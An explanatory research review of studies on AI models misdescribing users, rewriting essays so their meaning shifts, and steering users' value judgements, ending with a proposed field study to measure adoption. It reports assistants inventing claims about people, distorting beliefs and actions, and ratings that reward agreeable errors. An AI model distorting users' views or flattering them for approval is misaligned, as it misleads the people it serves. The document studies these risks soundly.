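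### How often assistants get people wrong

The most direct evidence from real accounts is the study of 2,050 ChatGPT memories by Dash and colleagues. They had a language model judge how well the user's messages supported each memory. It rated 77% as directly stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. About 9% therefore had poor support, but fewer may have been false. For example, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana" after someone asked for similar bands, which is weakly supported but probably true. Some "unsupported" memories may also have come from uploaded files that the judging model couldn't see.

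An AI's memory of a user can mislead even when it is well supported. In *Before Bringing It Up* (2026), a study of AI companions, one user complained that the AI treated them as "introverted" in every situation, though they were sometimes outgoing. Another thought a week was long enough for an AI to remember a passing mood.

*The Personalization Mirage* reports much higher rates. Twelve models received three facts about an invented person, then did tasks such as writing the person's dating profile. Depending on the model, 35% to 49% of the claims about the person went beyond what the facts reasonably implied. The average was 27% for choosing a gift and 59% for describing the person's apartment. Describing an apartment from three facts is hard to do without making things up, so these rates are better treated as an upper limit for stored profiles.

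In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026), 18 ChatGPT users rated 215 inferences that the researchers' software had drawn from their chat histories. They rated 77% as accurate and were neutral about 7%, leaving about 16% inaccurate. One participant objected that the software had treated a single request as a habit. The sample wasn't typical, because participants chose about half of the inferences for standing out and the software chose the rest for their sensitivity. The study also didn't test how readily participants would have accepted someone else's profile as their own.

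An assistant may also mistake its own suggestion for the user's view. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with 160 scenarios in *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established*. In one, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches, and the user either agrees or moves on without answering. When a pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it if the user agreed and ask if the user never answered. Even the best combinations of model and memory system got both cases right only 23% of the time. The scenarios concerned standing arrangements, but the same failure could lead an assistant to treat its own remark that "tradition seems to matter to you" as something the user said.

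### When editing changes the meaning

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. The students' own revisions had changed the meaning slightly and in different directions, but the models changed it more and mostly in the same direction, even when told only to correct the grammar. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". The grammar edit kept this conclusion but reversed the reason for it, saying that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits".

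In a separate experiment, 100 people wrote about whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use an AI model. Compared with people who wrote without AI, those who relied on it heavily felt their essays were less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among heavy users. However, participants chose how much to use the model, and people without a firm opinion may have used it more.

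AI rewriting also changes personal writing. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) had three leading models rewrite 300 personal narratives. Telling the models to preserve the writer's voice reduced what they added but did less to stop them from removing contractions and first-person wording.

None of these studies measured what share of edits misstate what the writer thinks. They used software to measure how much the meaning and style of whole texts changed, and these measures can show a large change even when a text's main claim stays the same. To find the share, researchers would have to ask writers to compare the two versions sentence by sentence.

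### What researchers found in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of ordinary use, analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways an assistant could disempower someone: by distorting their beliefs about reality, their value judgements or their actions. A distorted value judgement is one that isn't authentic to the person's values. For example, an assistant might pressure someone who cares about a forest into adopting the view that economic needs should come first.

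Because a transcript rarely reveals someone's authentic values, the researchers measured the potential for distortion. For value judgements, this means how far the user hands moral questions over to the assistant. Anthropic, which makes Claude and employs some of the researchers, published the rates:

| Potential for value judgement distortion | What happens in the conversation | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
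| Mild | The user occasionally asks for the AI's opinion on values but keeps the final say | About 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | The user regularly treats the AI as a judge of right and wrong | About 1 in 210 |
| Severe | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to the AI | About 1 in 2,100 |

A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest for each kind of distortion and for four risk factors, including emotional attachment and vulnerability. Software grouped summaries of similar conversations, so the researchers could describe patterns without reading anyone's chats.

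To check the ratings, one person labelled 50 conversations on all seven scales. The model gave the same rating in 74% of the 350 comparisons and was within one level in 96%. Agreement within one level is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since a rating of "mild" would pass whether the person had chosen "none", "mild" or "moderate". A check this small also can't establish the accuracy of very low rates. If the model wrongly rated one in 2,100 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce the reported figure. The first filter could also make the rates too low, because it removed about 12% of the conversations that the full ratings would have marked as moderate or severe.

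The table also leaves out the error in the opening case. The coding rules treat a description of what a user is like as a claim about reality, so "tradition matters a good deal to you" would come under reality distortion. About 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, but that category also covers conspiracy theories and guesses about what other people think. The model rated each conversation in isolation, so it would probably miss an ordinary-looking summary that contradicts what the user said in an earlier chat.

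### "It wasn't me"

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that distortion had actually happened, such as users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found signs of distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and of distorted beliefs in 0.048%. They found no distorted value judgements, but they had found no clear examples on which to test the classifier for these.

In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write, often to a romantic interest or a relative. Many regretted it at once, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". They had approved the words and recognised that the words weren't their own only after sending them. That resembles late noticing in a swap experiment, although some may have disowned the message because it went badly. Someone who sent a similar message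 and got a warm reply would have had little reason to return and complain.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The share was below average when there were signs of a distorted action or value judgement, but above average when someone seemed to have adopted a false belief. People may just like direct advice, and those who leave ratings aren't typical users. Still, a company that used thumbs-up ratings to check its assistant's descriptions of people could reward errors that users find agreeable.

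The main thing missing from these records is the person's earlier answer. Suppose a user asks whether they were wrong to skip a family wedding, the assistant says that loyalty to family should come first, and the user replies, "You're right." The transcript would look the same whether they had always thought so, changed their mind after reflection, or given up a view they held that morning.

### From a laboratory rate to a real-world frequency

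To estimate how often people adopt a wrong description unawares, a researcher can multiply three shares:

frequency = share of descriptions that are wrong × share of those that go unnoticed × share of the unnoticed ones that people adopt

The calculation below is invented. It counts statements about a user's values that an assistant has shown the user. A user "adopts" a statement if, because of it, their own rating is on the wrong side of the scale a week later.

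| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 4% | 10% | 40% |
| Unnoticed, if wrong | 20% | 50% | 80% |
| Adopted, if unnoticed | 1% | 10% | 25% |
| Result per 100,000 statements | 8 | 500 | 8,000 |

The error rates range from the rate of unsupported ChatGPT memories to the rate of invented claims reported in *The Personalization Mirage*. The shares of substitutions that go unnoticed cover most of the range found in swap experiments. The highest adoption figure comes from the Lund work on altered political opinions, where accepting an alteration left an extra 20% to 27% of answers on the other side after a week. The lowest is a guess, set low to allow for the possibility that people know their own values better than their views on school policy.

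The high result is 1,000 times the low one, but all three shares are unlikely to be at the same extreme. Suppose each range is a 95% interval, symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, and the three uncertainties are independent. The ranges span factors of 10, 4 and 25, whose base-10 logarithms are 1, 0.60 and 1.40. They combine as follows:

√(1² + 0.60² + 1.40²) = 1.82, and 10^1.82 ≈ 66

The result is then uncertain by a factor of 66, from about 30 to 2,100 per 100,000.

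Adoption is the most uncertain of the three. If researchers knew it exactly, the overall uncertainty would shrink from a factor of 66 to about 15. Knowing the unnoticed share exactly would reduce it only to about 52. Most choice blindness research has focused on noticing, so a first measurement of whether people adopt an assistant's mistakes about their values would improve this estimate more than another precise noticing rate.

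The shares also have to describe the same kind of error. Researchers usually reverse a person's answer, while an assistant is more likely to exaggerate something the person did say. An exaggeration may be harder to notice and easier to believe, so combining error rates from real memories with noticing rates from reversals could underestimate how often people adopt an assistant's errors. In ordinary use, an assistant may also repeat the same mistake for months.

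A small rate per statement can add up for one person. In the study by Dash and colleagues, the 65 people whose accounts contained memories had about 32 each. At the middle rate of 0.5%, and if errors were independent, someone who read that many statements about their values would have about a 15% chance of adopting at least one wrong one. Adopting a wrong statement may change nothing that matters to the person, so this is not a rate of harm.

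### A field study with a record of earlier values

A field study could measure all three shares in the same people, using the assistant's own mistakes. It could run for about three months:

1. Participants agree to take part and learn that the assistant may describe them wrongly. They rate their values twice, a week apart, on a plain web page.
2. They use an assistant for a month, in an account made for the study. Software drafts a profile from their chats, but neither the participants nor the assistant can see it.
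3. The software randomly assigns participants to two groups. For one group, the assistant starts using the profile and shows it to them, with a button for corrections. For the other group, the profile stays hidden.
4. Two months later, everyone rates their values again without seeing the profile.
5. Everyone then checks the profile, statement by statement, and says which errors they had noticed before.

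After the last step, the researcher compares the profile with the first ratings to find the mismatches. Waiting until then means that nobody knowingly leaves a participant with a wrong description. Adoption is how much further the group that saw the mismatched statements moved towards them than the hidden group did. The hidden group's movement shows how far people would have moved anyway, for example through regression to the mean.

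The participants' own check can't replace the first ratings, because someone who has adopted a wrong statement will call it accurate and may no longer remember that it came from the assistant. The first ratings can also be wrong, so at the end participants should see each mismatched statement beside their original answer and say which fits better. Shang and colleagues made this comparison easier by presenting the AI's profile in the same format as the self-ratings. Monteiro and colleagues linked each inference to the messages behind it and collected only the inferences that participants chose to share.

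The study needs its own memory system because users of commercial assistants can't check everything the assistants have stored about them. In an audit of five products, *FORGETMENOT* (2026) found that the memory pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Replika showed between 25% and 40% of the personal attributes tested, while those of Gemini and Copilot showed none. Asking the assistants about particular attributes revealed more than the memory pages did.

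The field study would also have to be large. The invented swap experiment needed about 324 people per group at the end, all with a target answer. If only half of the field study's participants had a mismatch in their profile, it would need about 650 per group, plus extra to cover dropouts. A researcher who can't run a study that large could start with the first two steps and the final check. That would give a better estimate of the error rate with a few hundred people, but it would not measure adoption.
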